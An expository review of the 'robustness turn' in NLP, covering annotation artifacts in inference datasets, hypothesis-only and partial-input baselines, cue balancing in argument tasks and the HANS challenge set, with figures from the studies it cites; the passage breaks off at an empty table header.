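# The robustness turn in natural language processing: annotation artifacts, challenge sets, contrast sets and behavioral testing

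## Why did a high test score stop counting as evidence of language understanding?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to work with human language, for example by translating a text, answering questions about it or judging whether a review is favourable. In the 2010s, researchers tracked progress mainly with benchmarks, shared datasets on which anyone could score a system and compare it with others. Between about 2017 and 2022, a series of studies showed that models with high benchmark scores often relied on accidental patterns in the data. Researchers responded with new kinds of test, which included examples written to make the best current model fail and test suites modelled on those used in software engineering.

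### How researchers built a benchmark

Researchers usually started with a body of text and paid workers on a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to write or label thousands of examples. They then split the examples at random, trained a model on the larger part, and reported its score on the smaller part, which it had not seen in training. Held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data make up an *in-distribution test set*.

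The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a typical case. It tests a narrow form of reading comprehension, in which a system is given a paragraph and a question and must pick out the stretch of the paragraph that answers it. For example, when asked what causes precipitation to fall, the system must pick "gravity" out of a passage on rainfall. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, drew 536 articles from Wikipedia and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to development (the part on which researchers tune a model) and 10% to the final test. They paid workers $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph, and collected 107,785 questions. To discourage copying, they reminded workers to use their own words and blocked copy and paste from the paragraph.

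Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open a second (the hypothesis). The label for the open case is "neutral". For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one new sentence of each kind. Their instructions illustrated the task with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

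| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

In SNLI, both sentences in a pair must describe the same scene. Without this rule many labels would be arbitrary, since "a boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both refer to the same boat. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. Four more people then labelled a tenth of the pairs again, including the whole test set. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. Careless labelling therefore does not explain the faults that later studies found in SNLI.

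Captions are short and literal, and by 2017 the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore collected a successor, MultiNLI (often MNLI). It has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. The training data cover only five of the genres. Half of the test data come from those five (the matched set) and half from the other five (the mismatched set).

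Two more tasks recur in this literature. Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable; the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for example, uses sentences from film reviews. Machine translation has no single right output, so evaluators either compare a system's translation automatically with a human one or ask people to judge it.

### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of test items a system labels correctly. It means little without the *chance level*, the score a system can get without learning anything. With three equally common labels, chance is about 33%, and always choosing the most common label on SNLI scores 34.3%. The chance level depends on how the labels are defined. When Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailed" class, the same strategy scored 66%.

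When one class is much more common than the other, researchers often report F1 as well. It is calculated as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of a system's positive answers that are right and recall (R) is the share of the actual positives that it finds. F1 is high only when both are high. SQuAD applies the same formula to words, ignoring articles. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough", both returned words are in the reference (P = 1), and they cover two of its four counted words (R = 0.5). F1 is therefore 0.67, while the stricter exact-match score is zero. Each test question has several reference answers, and the system is scored against the closest one. The reported figure is the average over all questions, usually out of 100, and random guessing scores 4.3 on that scale.

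The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) drew on existing English datasets, including MultiNLI and the film-review sentences, for its nine tasks and ranked systems on a public leaderboard by their average score. The name implied a broader test of language ability than any single dataset had provided. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that presenting GLUE and its successor as "general-purpose" suggested that success on these tasks meant progress towards a full solution to language understanding.

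### How systems reached the human score

Most of the systems that climbed the GLUE leaderboard were *fine-tuned encoders*, a pattern that *BERT* set (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. In BERT, each list reflects the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues first trained the network on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. They then fine-tuned it by adding one small output layer and training the whole network further on a single labelled task, such as MultiNLI. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one specialised processor, so any group could adapt the same pretrained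 network to its own task. RoBERTa, a widely used successor, is also pretrained and then fine-tuned.

Systems quickly caught up with people on SQuAD. The best F1 score was 67.75 in August 2016, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In 2017, when *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) questioned what such scores meant, the leading system scored 84.7 and humans scored 91.2. A system passed the human score in September 2018, and an ensemble of BERT models soon reached 93.2. Systems passed the human score on GLUE even faster. In May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put the human average at 87.1 and the best system at 83.9. By early July the best system had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder replacement for GLUE.

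These human figures are less reliable than they look. The SQuAD figure came from scoring one worker's answer against the others' answers, a method that *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, judged likely to understate human accuracy. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, used a different method and reported a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD. By that measure, the leading system of 2017 had already surpassed people.

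On GLUE, the human annotators had short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, while BERT had up to 393,000 training examples. BERT beat them by more than 12 F1 points at recognising duplicate questions from Quora, but Nangia and Bowman concede that they found it hard to write concise instructions that matched that dataset's labels. A system can outscore people on such a task by learning the dataset's particular labelling conventions. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its GLUE average dropped from 80.5 to 68.5. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, add that a system can exploit spurious correlations between training and test items that people cannot find.

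GLUE's own diagnostic set hinted that the benchmark's overall score overstated language understanding. The set accompanied the nine tasks and contained about 1,100 hand-built NLI examples, tagged by phenomenon, such as double negation. In July 2019, when the overall score had already passed the human estimate of 87.1, model performance on the diagnostic set was only 0.42 on a correlation measure where guessing scores 0. Six NLP researchers averaged 0.80. They were a stronger group than the crowd workers used for the overall human estimate, but that hardly accounts for so wide a gap.

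### What a random split cannot show

Suppose a researcher pays workers to write 10,000 short restaurant reviews, half of them favourable. The workers are in a hurry, and nine in ten favourable reviews end with an exclamation mark, compared with one in ten unfavourable reviews. The researcher shuffles the reviews and sets 2,000 aside for testing. A program that looks only at the final punctuation mark will score about 90% on both the training and test reviews. A program that reads the words but misjudges one review in ten because of sarcasm will also score about 90%, so their test scores don't show which one reads the words. Testing them on reviews from another source, where favourable and unfavourable reviews end with exclamation marks equally often, would reveal the difference, because the first program's score would fall to 50%.

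An *annotation artifact* is a pattern that the data-collection procedure leaves in the examples and that reveals the label. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on most examples in a dataset without requiring the ability the dataset was meant to test.

The difficulty lies in the arithmetic of the score. Jia and Liang write standard accuracy as an average:

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(x, f)

D is the test set, |D| is the number of items in it, and v(x, f) is the score that model f earns on item x. The formula does not include how f arrives at its answers. If two rules give different answers on only a small share ε of the inputs that the collection procedure produces, their expected accuracies differ by at most ε, however often they disagree on other inputs. A larger test set does not remove this limit, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same average.

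A random split between training and test data catches memorisation, as intended. One classifier that Bowman and colleagues tried on SNLI, built on individual words and word pairs, scored 99.7% on the training data but 78.2% on the test data. However, a random split does not detect a model's reliance on regularities that hold in both sets.

MultiNLI's mismatched half does not close this gap, even though its genres never occur in training, because crowd workers wrote both halves to almost the same instructions. ESIM, a neural network then among the best on SNLI, scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched. Similar scores would be expected whether the model had learned to draw inferences or had learned how crowd workers write hypotheses. ESIM's accuracy dropped far more between datasets: it scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI and 60.7% after training on MultiNLI. The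 collection procedure need not be the only cause of that drop, since SNLI is built from captions, which are an unusual genre.

Ordinary training does not steer a model away from shortcuts either. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which introduced the HANS challenge set, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) argue that when a shallow rule already gives the correct output for most training examples, the training objective does little to make a model learn anything harder.

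### Warnings before 2018

Researchers had already found this problem in individual datasets. In 2014, Lai and Hockenmaier found that surface features, such as the presence of negation, could predict many of the labels in SICK, an older inference dataset. In 2016, Chen, Bolton and Manning examined a reading-comprehension dataset generated automatically from CNN and Daily Mail news stories. They concluded that it required less reasoning than people had thought and that systems had nearly reached the highest achievable score. Studies in 2016 and 2017 showed that leading systems for answering questions about pictures exploited biases in the annotations. Two 2017 papers examined a test in which a system picks the right ending for a short story, and found that models trained on the endings alone matched the best results.

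At first these looked like defects of particular datasets that better data would fix. Bowman and colleagues blamed SICK's partly automatic construction for its spurious patterns and had people write every hypothesis in SNLI. Rajpurkar and colleagues offered SQuAD as a human-written alternative to the semi-automatic news dataset. The next criticisms were harder to deal with because they applied to these replacements. Jia and Liang challenged SQuAD in July 2017, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier could often predict the labels in SNLI and MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone.

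Also in 2017, a shared task (an open competition on a common problem) called "Build It, Break It" had some teams build language systems and others write examples to make those systems fail. Wang and colleagues modeled GLUE's diagnostic set partly on this task.

### The main works, 2017 to 2022

- 2017: Jia and Liang add distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs.
- 2017: The "Build It, Break It" shared task pits system builders against writers of hard examples.
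- 2018: Gururangan and colleagues and, in parallel, Poliak and colleagues test NLI datasets with the premise removed.
- 2018: Zellers and colleagues use adversarial filtering, the automatic removal or replacement of examples that a chosen model finds easy, to build the sentence-completion dataset SWAG.
- 2019: McCoy and colleagues publish HANS, a challenge set for three suspected shortcuts in NLI.
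- 2019: TextFooler attacks text classifiers by swapping words for near-synonyms.
- 2020: Adversarial NLI collects examples that people write, over several rounds, to defeat current models.
- 2020: Contrast sets group a test example with small edits of it, most of which change the correct answer.
- 2020: CheckList carries the methods of software testing over to language systems.
- 2021: Dynabench offers a standing platform for writing examples against current models.
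- 2021: The theory of competency problems sets out when a correlation between one word and a label counts as an artifact.
- 2022: HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) includes robustness among the measures in a broad evaluation of large language models.

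## How could a model find the right label from half of the input?

An NLI label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs in a field but follows from one about two cats sitting on a sofa. Gururangan and colleagues tested this assumption by training a classifier on only the hypotheses and labels of SNLI and MultiNLI. A model given only part of the input is called a *partial-input baseline*, and its score shows how well that part alone predicts the label.

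They chose fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. If the hypotheses contained no clues, fastText could do no better than always choosing the most common label. It did much better:

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

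Two other classifiers gave similar results, so the leak does not depend on fastText. It was also nearly as large on the mismatched items, whose genres were not in the training data, so the cues can't come mainly from the subject matter of particular genres.

### How the instructions produced the cues

From the words that cluster under each label, Gururangan and colleagues inferred the habits that workers adopted to write their three sentences quickly.

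Workers often contradicted a premise by negating something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction. "Sleeping" does too, because it rules out almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" probably does because many of the pictures showed dogs. Workers wrote entailed sentences by making the premise vaguer. They replaced a dog with an "animal", a guitar with an "instrument" and a beach with "outdoors", and turned exact numbers into "some" or "at least". They wrote neutral sentences by adding a plausible detail that the premise left open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite"), or a purpose or cause, often introduced with "because".

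The instructions contained examples of several of these habits. In the example with the two dogs, the entailed sentence changes "dogs" to "animals", drops the number and places them "outdoors", while the neutral one adds the purpose "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example likely primed the workers, but they did not test this by collecting new data with different instructions.

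The same habits affected sentence length. Added details made neutral hypotheses longer, with a median of nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length was less useful for predicting the label in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres are more varied.

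### Measuring how much a word gives away

To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between each word and each class in the training data:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A ratio of 1, and so a PMI of zero, means that the word's presence doesn't change the probability of the class.

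Suppose the three classes are equally common, and a word appears in 5% of contradiction hypotheses and 0.5% of hypotheses in each of the other two classes. The joint probability of the word and the contradiction label is 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.0167. The word's overall frequency is (0.05 + 0.005 + 0.005)/3 = 0.02, so the product of the word's and the label's separate probabilities is 0.02 × 1/3, or about 0.0067. The ratio of the joint probability to this product is 2.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.92. With three equally common classes, the ratio can be at most 3, and it reaches 3 only if the word occurs in just one class.

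Five out of six hypotheses containing this word are contradictions, but the word occurs in only 2% of hypotheses. A rule that used it and guessed everywhere else would therefore beat chance by only one percentage point. FastText's lead of almost 33 points on SNLI must come from many cues. Consistent with this, Gururangan and colleagues observed that even the most informative words were not very frequent.

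Rare words can reach a high ratio by chance, when their few occurrences happen to share a label. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts to suppress such words. If a word occurs ten times, always in contradictions, its counts become 110, 100 and 100, and its ratio drops from 3 to about 1.06.

### Which other datasets leaked

At the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten inference datasets. It clearly beat the most common label on six:

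| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | Workers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Researchers converted data from another task | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Researchers converted exam-style questions and answers | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | A program generated them | 57.3% | 62.6% |
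| FN+ | Researchers converted data from another task | 57.5% | 61.1% |

On SPR, the network beat the best published result of 80.6%, which came from a system that had access to the premises. The largest relative gains came on datasets where workers wrote the hypotheses. However, the four datasets without a gain are the four smallest, with about 10,000 examples or fewer, so the network may have had too little data to learn their cues.

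*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, points out that a high score does not identify the cue. Poliak and colleagues had to look for cues in each dataset separately. In SNLI, they found single words that indicated the label, much as Gururangan and colleagues had. In FN+, whose hypotheses replace one word of the premise with a supposed paraphrase, few words indicated the label, but bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical. Among sentences that the network classified correctly, 88% of 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that were not entailed.

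SPR is a harder case because a person could also label some of its hypotheses correctly from the hypothesis alone. They follow templates, and the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different category of bias, because knowledge of the world is a legitimate part of understanding language, even if such items do not test inference from a premise. Researchers later tried to define formally which correlations count as spurious.

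Reading comprehension datasets had similar problems. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) retrained existing systems after scrambling one half of the input. They either assigned questions to passages at random or replaced each passage with gibberish that contained the candidate answers in random places. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, which uses computer-generated stories, a system reached 91% accuracy from the question alone, compared with 93% when it also had the story. On another, a system reached 100% from the story alone.

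In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, one system scored 55.7% without the first 20 sentences and 52.5% with them. A stronger system benefited from those sentences when the missing word was a name, scoring 74.9% with them and 50.6% without, so a leak in the data does not affect every model equally.

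On SQuAD, a system with an F1 score of 79.1 on the full input fell to 4.0 with the question alone and 14.8 with the passage alone, and Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. But a dataset can pass this partial-input test and still reward a shortcut. Jia and Liang had shown a year earlier that a distracting sentence could make SQuAD systems answer incorrectly.

Kaushik and Lipton wanted every new dataset and every claimed improvement to come with such baselines. Without them, readers can't tell whether a better score comes from matching questions to passages more accurately or from guessing better from the passage alone. They also suspected that the publishing process discourages reporting these baselines, because a conference may be more likely to accept a dataset paper that leaves out the unfavourable ones.

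### Easy and Hard items

To test how these dataset flaws affected the leading NLI models, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. Items that fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone became the Easy set, and the rest became the Hard set. They then trained three high-performing models on the original training data, including the premises, and scored them on both sets. DIIN, the best of the three, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. Across the three models and three test sets, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy ranged from about 21 to 30 points.

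Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, independently reached a similar result. A Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as independent evidence, scored 63.3% on SNLI hypotheses. Tsuchiya used it to split the test set, and two neural networks dropped from 87.8% to 57.8% and from 90.1% to 65.6% on the hard part.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap is evidence of some reliance, but artifacts may not account for all of it. Ambiguous or mislabelled items are likely to end up in the Hard set, because their wording suggests a different label from the official one, and these would lower any model's score. DIIN's 72.7% also suggests that the models used more than artifacts. The Hard set contains only items on which fastText's cues led to the wrong answer, so a model that followed only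 those cues would score zero on it.

Gururangan and colleagues give two reasons not to delete the Easy items from the dataset. First, deletion can create a new artifact. Removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Second, many Easy items are good examples of inference, and a model needs to learn, for instance, that a dog is an animal. The fault lies in how the items are distributed over the labels, not in any single item. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the cues across labels, varying the instructions, or running a baseline during collection to flag overused strategies.

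### An argument test with the cues balanced

The dataset for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task happened to allow exact balancing. Each item contains a claim, a reason and two candidate *warrants*, which are assumptions that link the reason to a conclusion. One warrant supports the claim and the other supports its opposite. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

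Guessing scores 50% on this task, and only one system in a 2018 competition exceeded 60%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were therefore surprised when BERT's best run of 20 reached 77%, just three points below people without training in the task. They doubted that BERT had the knowledge about monopolies and search engines that such items require.

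Given only the warrants, without the claim or reason, BERT scored 71% in its best run. The strongest single cue was "not", which appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of items. Choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time, but only 52% of the time in the test set, so "not" alone cannot explain the score. Niven and Kao also found other cue words. They added the small gains from restoring the claim and the reason separately to the 71%, and concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's 77% on the full input. That sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of different experiments.

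Niven and Kao got stronger evidence by adding a second version of every item, with the claim negated and the other warrant as the right answer. Each pair of warrants then appeared twice with opposite answers, so any rule that looked only at the warrants would score exactly 50%. When BERT was trained on the original data and tested on the expanded set, its best run fell to 53% and its median to 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result supports that conclusion if it is limited to BERT as fine-tuned on this task's 1,210 training items.

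*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had already tried mirrored items, but only in the training data. Its models then did no better than guessing, and the paper took this as a sign that models could not solve the task from words and phrases alone. The original test set still contained the cues, and BERT later exploited them.

### Does a model with the whole input ignore the premise?

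A successful hypothesis-only model shows that a cue exists, but not whether a model trained on both sentences uses it. Tsuchiya tried to observe this directly by taking the two networks trained on complete SNLI pairs and replacing every word of the test premises with an unknown-word symbol. On the easy items, the networks still scored 66.0% and 56.7%, where chance was about 37%. He concluded that on these items they were predicting labels from the hypothesis rather than performing inference.

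*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) explains why a test that blanks the premise is hard to interpret. A blank premise is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's answer to it may not reflect how it treats a normal premise. The premises also mattered in Tsuchiya's results, since the networks scored 22 and 33 points lower on the easy items when the premises were blanked.

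A better test still includes a real premise but changes its meaning. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) selected SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model classified correctly. They then rewrote 300 premises by hand so that a different label became right. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was originally paired with a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer.

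RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI data, gave the new label for about 73% of the edited items, compared with 16% for a word-based model with access to both sentences. RoBERTa did best when the label changed from contradiction to entailment (90%) and worst when it changed from neutral to entailment (42%). Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are warning signs, because they show that a model could ignore the premise but not that it does. Still, RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set, so the old cues may have had some influence on its answers, although the edited items could also be harder for other reasons.

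Editing by hand limits such a test to a few hundred items. Elazar and colleagues automated it by replacing the premise with one drawn at random from another item. The new pair is almost always unrelated, so the right label is "neutral". In a check of 50 items from each dataset, the label changed as expected in 92% to 100% of cases. They took the items that a model had not originally labeled neutral and counted how often it changed its answer after the swap. Across ten datasets in four tasks, the results depended mainly on the dataset. Some models ignored part of the input on some data, but a strong correlation in the data did not guarantee that a model relied on it. GPT-3, a large language model that learned the task from examples in its prompt, changed its answer less often as the number of examples grew, even as its test accuracy improved.

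### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

By 2019, researchers were also using partial-input baselines in the other direction, treating a low score as proof that a dataset was sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a counterexample. They inserted one code word into the premise of each SNLI item and another into the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

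| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither half alone reveals the code. But a model that receives both halves can determine the label from the code words without understanding English.

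Real data contain weaker versions of this pattern. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, then on the hypotheses plus the last noun of each premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so with one extra noun the model correctly classified 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The two don't contradict each other, but children near a camera in the training captions tend to be smiling at it, so a hypothesis about a crying child is usually labeled a contradiction.

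Niven and Kao encountered a combined cue of this kind when they trained BERT on the mirrored items. Its accuracy rose above chance again, which they attributed to word statistics that spanned claims and warrants. SWAG, a sentence-completion dataset, shows the practical risk. Its makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT, which saw the full input, solved it easily.

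### Artifacts in recent data

Artifacts can come from how researchers construct a dataset as well as from crowd workers. In fact verification, a system receives a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not provide enough information. For the third label, researchers must supply evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim. They can insert a fixed "no evidence" marker, an unrelated passage, or a related passage that lacks the necessary information.

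In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built versions of SciFact, a 2020 dataset of scientific claims, that differed only in this choice. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the version with the fixed marker. The model's F1 score for the third label was 1.000 on test items with the same marker and 0.000 on items with related but insufficient evidence. The pattern was the same in all five runs of each of three encoders.

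The marker is a deliberately extreme case, but DeBERTa also learned the wrong cue from unrelated passages. After training on those, it recognised only 22% of 54 items in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was related but insufficient. Training on a mixture of five constructions raised this to about 92%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small LLM, recognised 96% of the 54 items without any fine-tuning, partly because it overused the label, but only 1% after fine-tuning on the marker version. Fine-tuning on flawed data can therefore make a model depend on a shortcut it did not depend on before.

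Qiu and colleagues created these versions themselves, so their results show how an ordinary design decision produces an artifact, but not how many recent benchmarks contain one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined published benchmarks for a newer task, finding the step at which an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) went wrong. In one of them, τ-bench, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. The remaining labels followed a convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the label almost always marks the step at which the agent gave up, and a rule that always picks the last step almost always matches the label. On failures with a confirmed step, even the best rule based on position alone performed near chance.

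*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models as judges of such failures, distinguishes whether a cue exists from whether the judge uses it. It moves one cue within the record of a run and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from moving the cue.

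## How do challenge sets show which rule a model follows?

Unlike partial-input baselines, which look for cues in a dataset, a *challenge set* tests the trained model with items that isolate one phenomenon or suspected shortcut. Researchers state the suspected rule precisely enough to predict its answer to any input, then write examples on which that answer is wrong. A model that follows the rule will give the predicted wrong answers.

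For the restaurant reviews described earlier, a challenge set would contain favourable reviews without an exclamation mark and unfavourable reviews with one. The program that looks only at punctuation would score 0%, a program that guessed would score 50%, and the program that reads the words would still score about 90%. A score far below chance is more informative than a merely poor one, because guessing can't produce it.

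Challenge sets are older than the worries about SNLI and SQuAD. *ACES* (2022), a collection of challenge sets for translation metrics, traces the method to a 1990 paper on machine translation by King and Falkedal.

### Three rules for guessing entailment

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is the best-known challenge set for NLI. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, and they tested three versions of this rule:

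| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Example where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence that uses only its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

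The rules are nested: every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence is also a case of lexical overlap.

Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to adopt the overlap, subsequence and constituent rules. In the training data, 2,158 examples support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The counts are 1,274 to 72 for the subsequence rule and 1,004 to 58 for the constituent rule. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those with a second shortcut while keeping the first.

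The exceptions are also too rare to noticeably affect an ordinary score, since they make up less than 0.07% of the 392,702 training examples.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template pairs a premise of the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" with a hypothesis made of the second noun and the verb, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program filled each of the thirty templates 1,000 times. The correct answer is "not entailed" for every item where the heuristic fails, so a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect score if the set contained only those items.

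Two controls rule out simpler explanations for a model's results. The first pairs nouns with verbs so that every sentence is plausible. If the premise were "The student read the book" and the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis just because books don't read. The second covers verbs that can take either a noun or a clause. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples of "believed" with a noun would have little basis for recognizing this. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each of the constructions an item needs.

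### What the models did on HANS

They trained four models on MultiNLI. For HANS they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", which puts chance at 50%.

| Model | How it treats a sentence | MultiNLI | HANS, rule right | Overlap rule wrong | Subsequence rule wrong | Constituent rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | Unordered words | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
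| ESIM | A sequence of words | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | A grammatical tree | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Each word in the context of the others | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models were almost always right on examples where the rules give the correct answer and almost always wrong where they don't, as expected if the models follow those rules.

BERT's averages hide large differences between templates. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor". It rejected about half of the hypotheses that repeated a clause introduced by "if" or "unless", but none of those that repeated the main clause of such a sentence, such as "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers" paired with "The doctors helped the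 bankers".

BERT could probably tell a subject from an object, even though it failed on swaps. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Goldberg in which the same pretrained network did well at matching verbs to their subjects. They think BERT more likely failed because the examples in MultiNLI did not make clear how subjects and objects bear on inference. The model's design also matters. SPINN learned from the same examples as ESIM but did better on misleading subsequences and constituents, so the data must contain some signal against the rules.

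### Was the test simply too hard?

HANS sentences are odd, and some mislead people too. Psychologists had already found that some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" believe that Jerry played the violin. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave a sample of HANS to workers on Mechanical Turk and to three linguists who did not know the project. The linguists averaged 97% accuracy and the crowd workers 76%. Crowd workers had scored 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. The 76% may overstate crowd workers' accuracy, since it covers only the 95 participants who passed simple control questions and excludes the 105 who did not.

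However, the crowd workers' errors were balanced. They scored 75% when the right answer was "entailed" and 77% when it was "not entailed", whereas BERT scored above 95% on the first kind and below 20% on the second. Difficulty alone would not produce such a lopsided result.

### Retraining on the missing examples

McCoy and colleagues tested how much the training data contributed to these failures by generating 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, adding them to MultiNLI (an increase of about 8%) and retraining the models. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable Attention still scored only 26% on misleading overlap items. It ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the doctors visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctors".

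BERT might just have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each of which left six of the thirty types out of the training data and tested the model on those six. These are some of BERT's results:

| Withheld type | Correct answer | Trained on MultiNLI | With other HANS types added |
|---|---|---|---|
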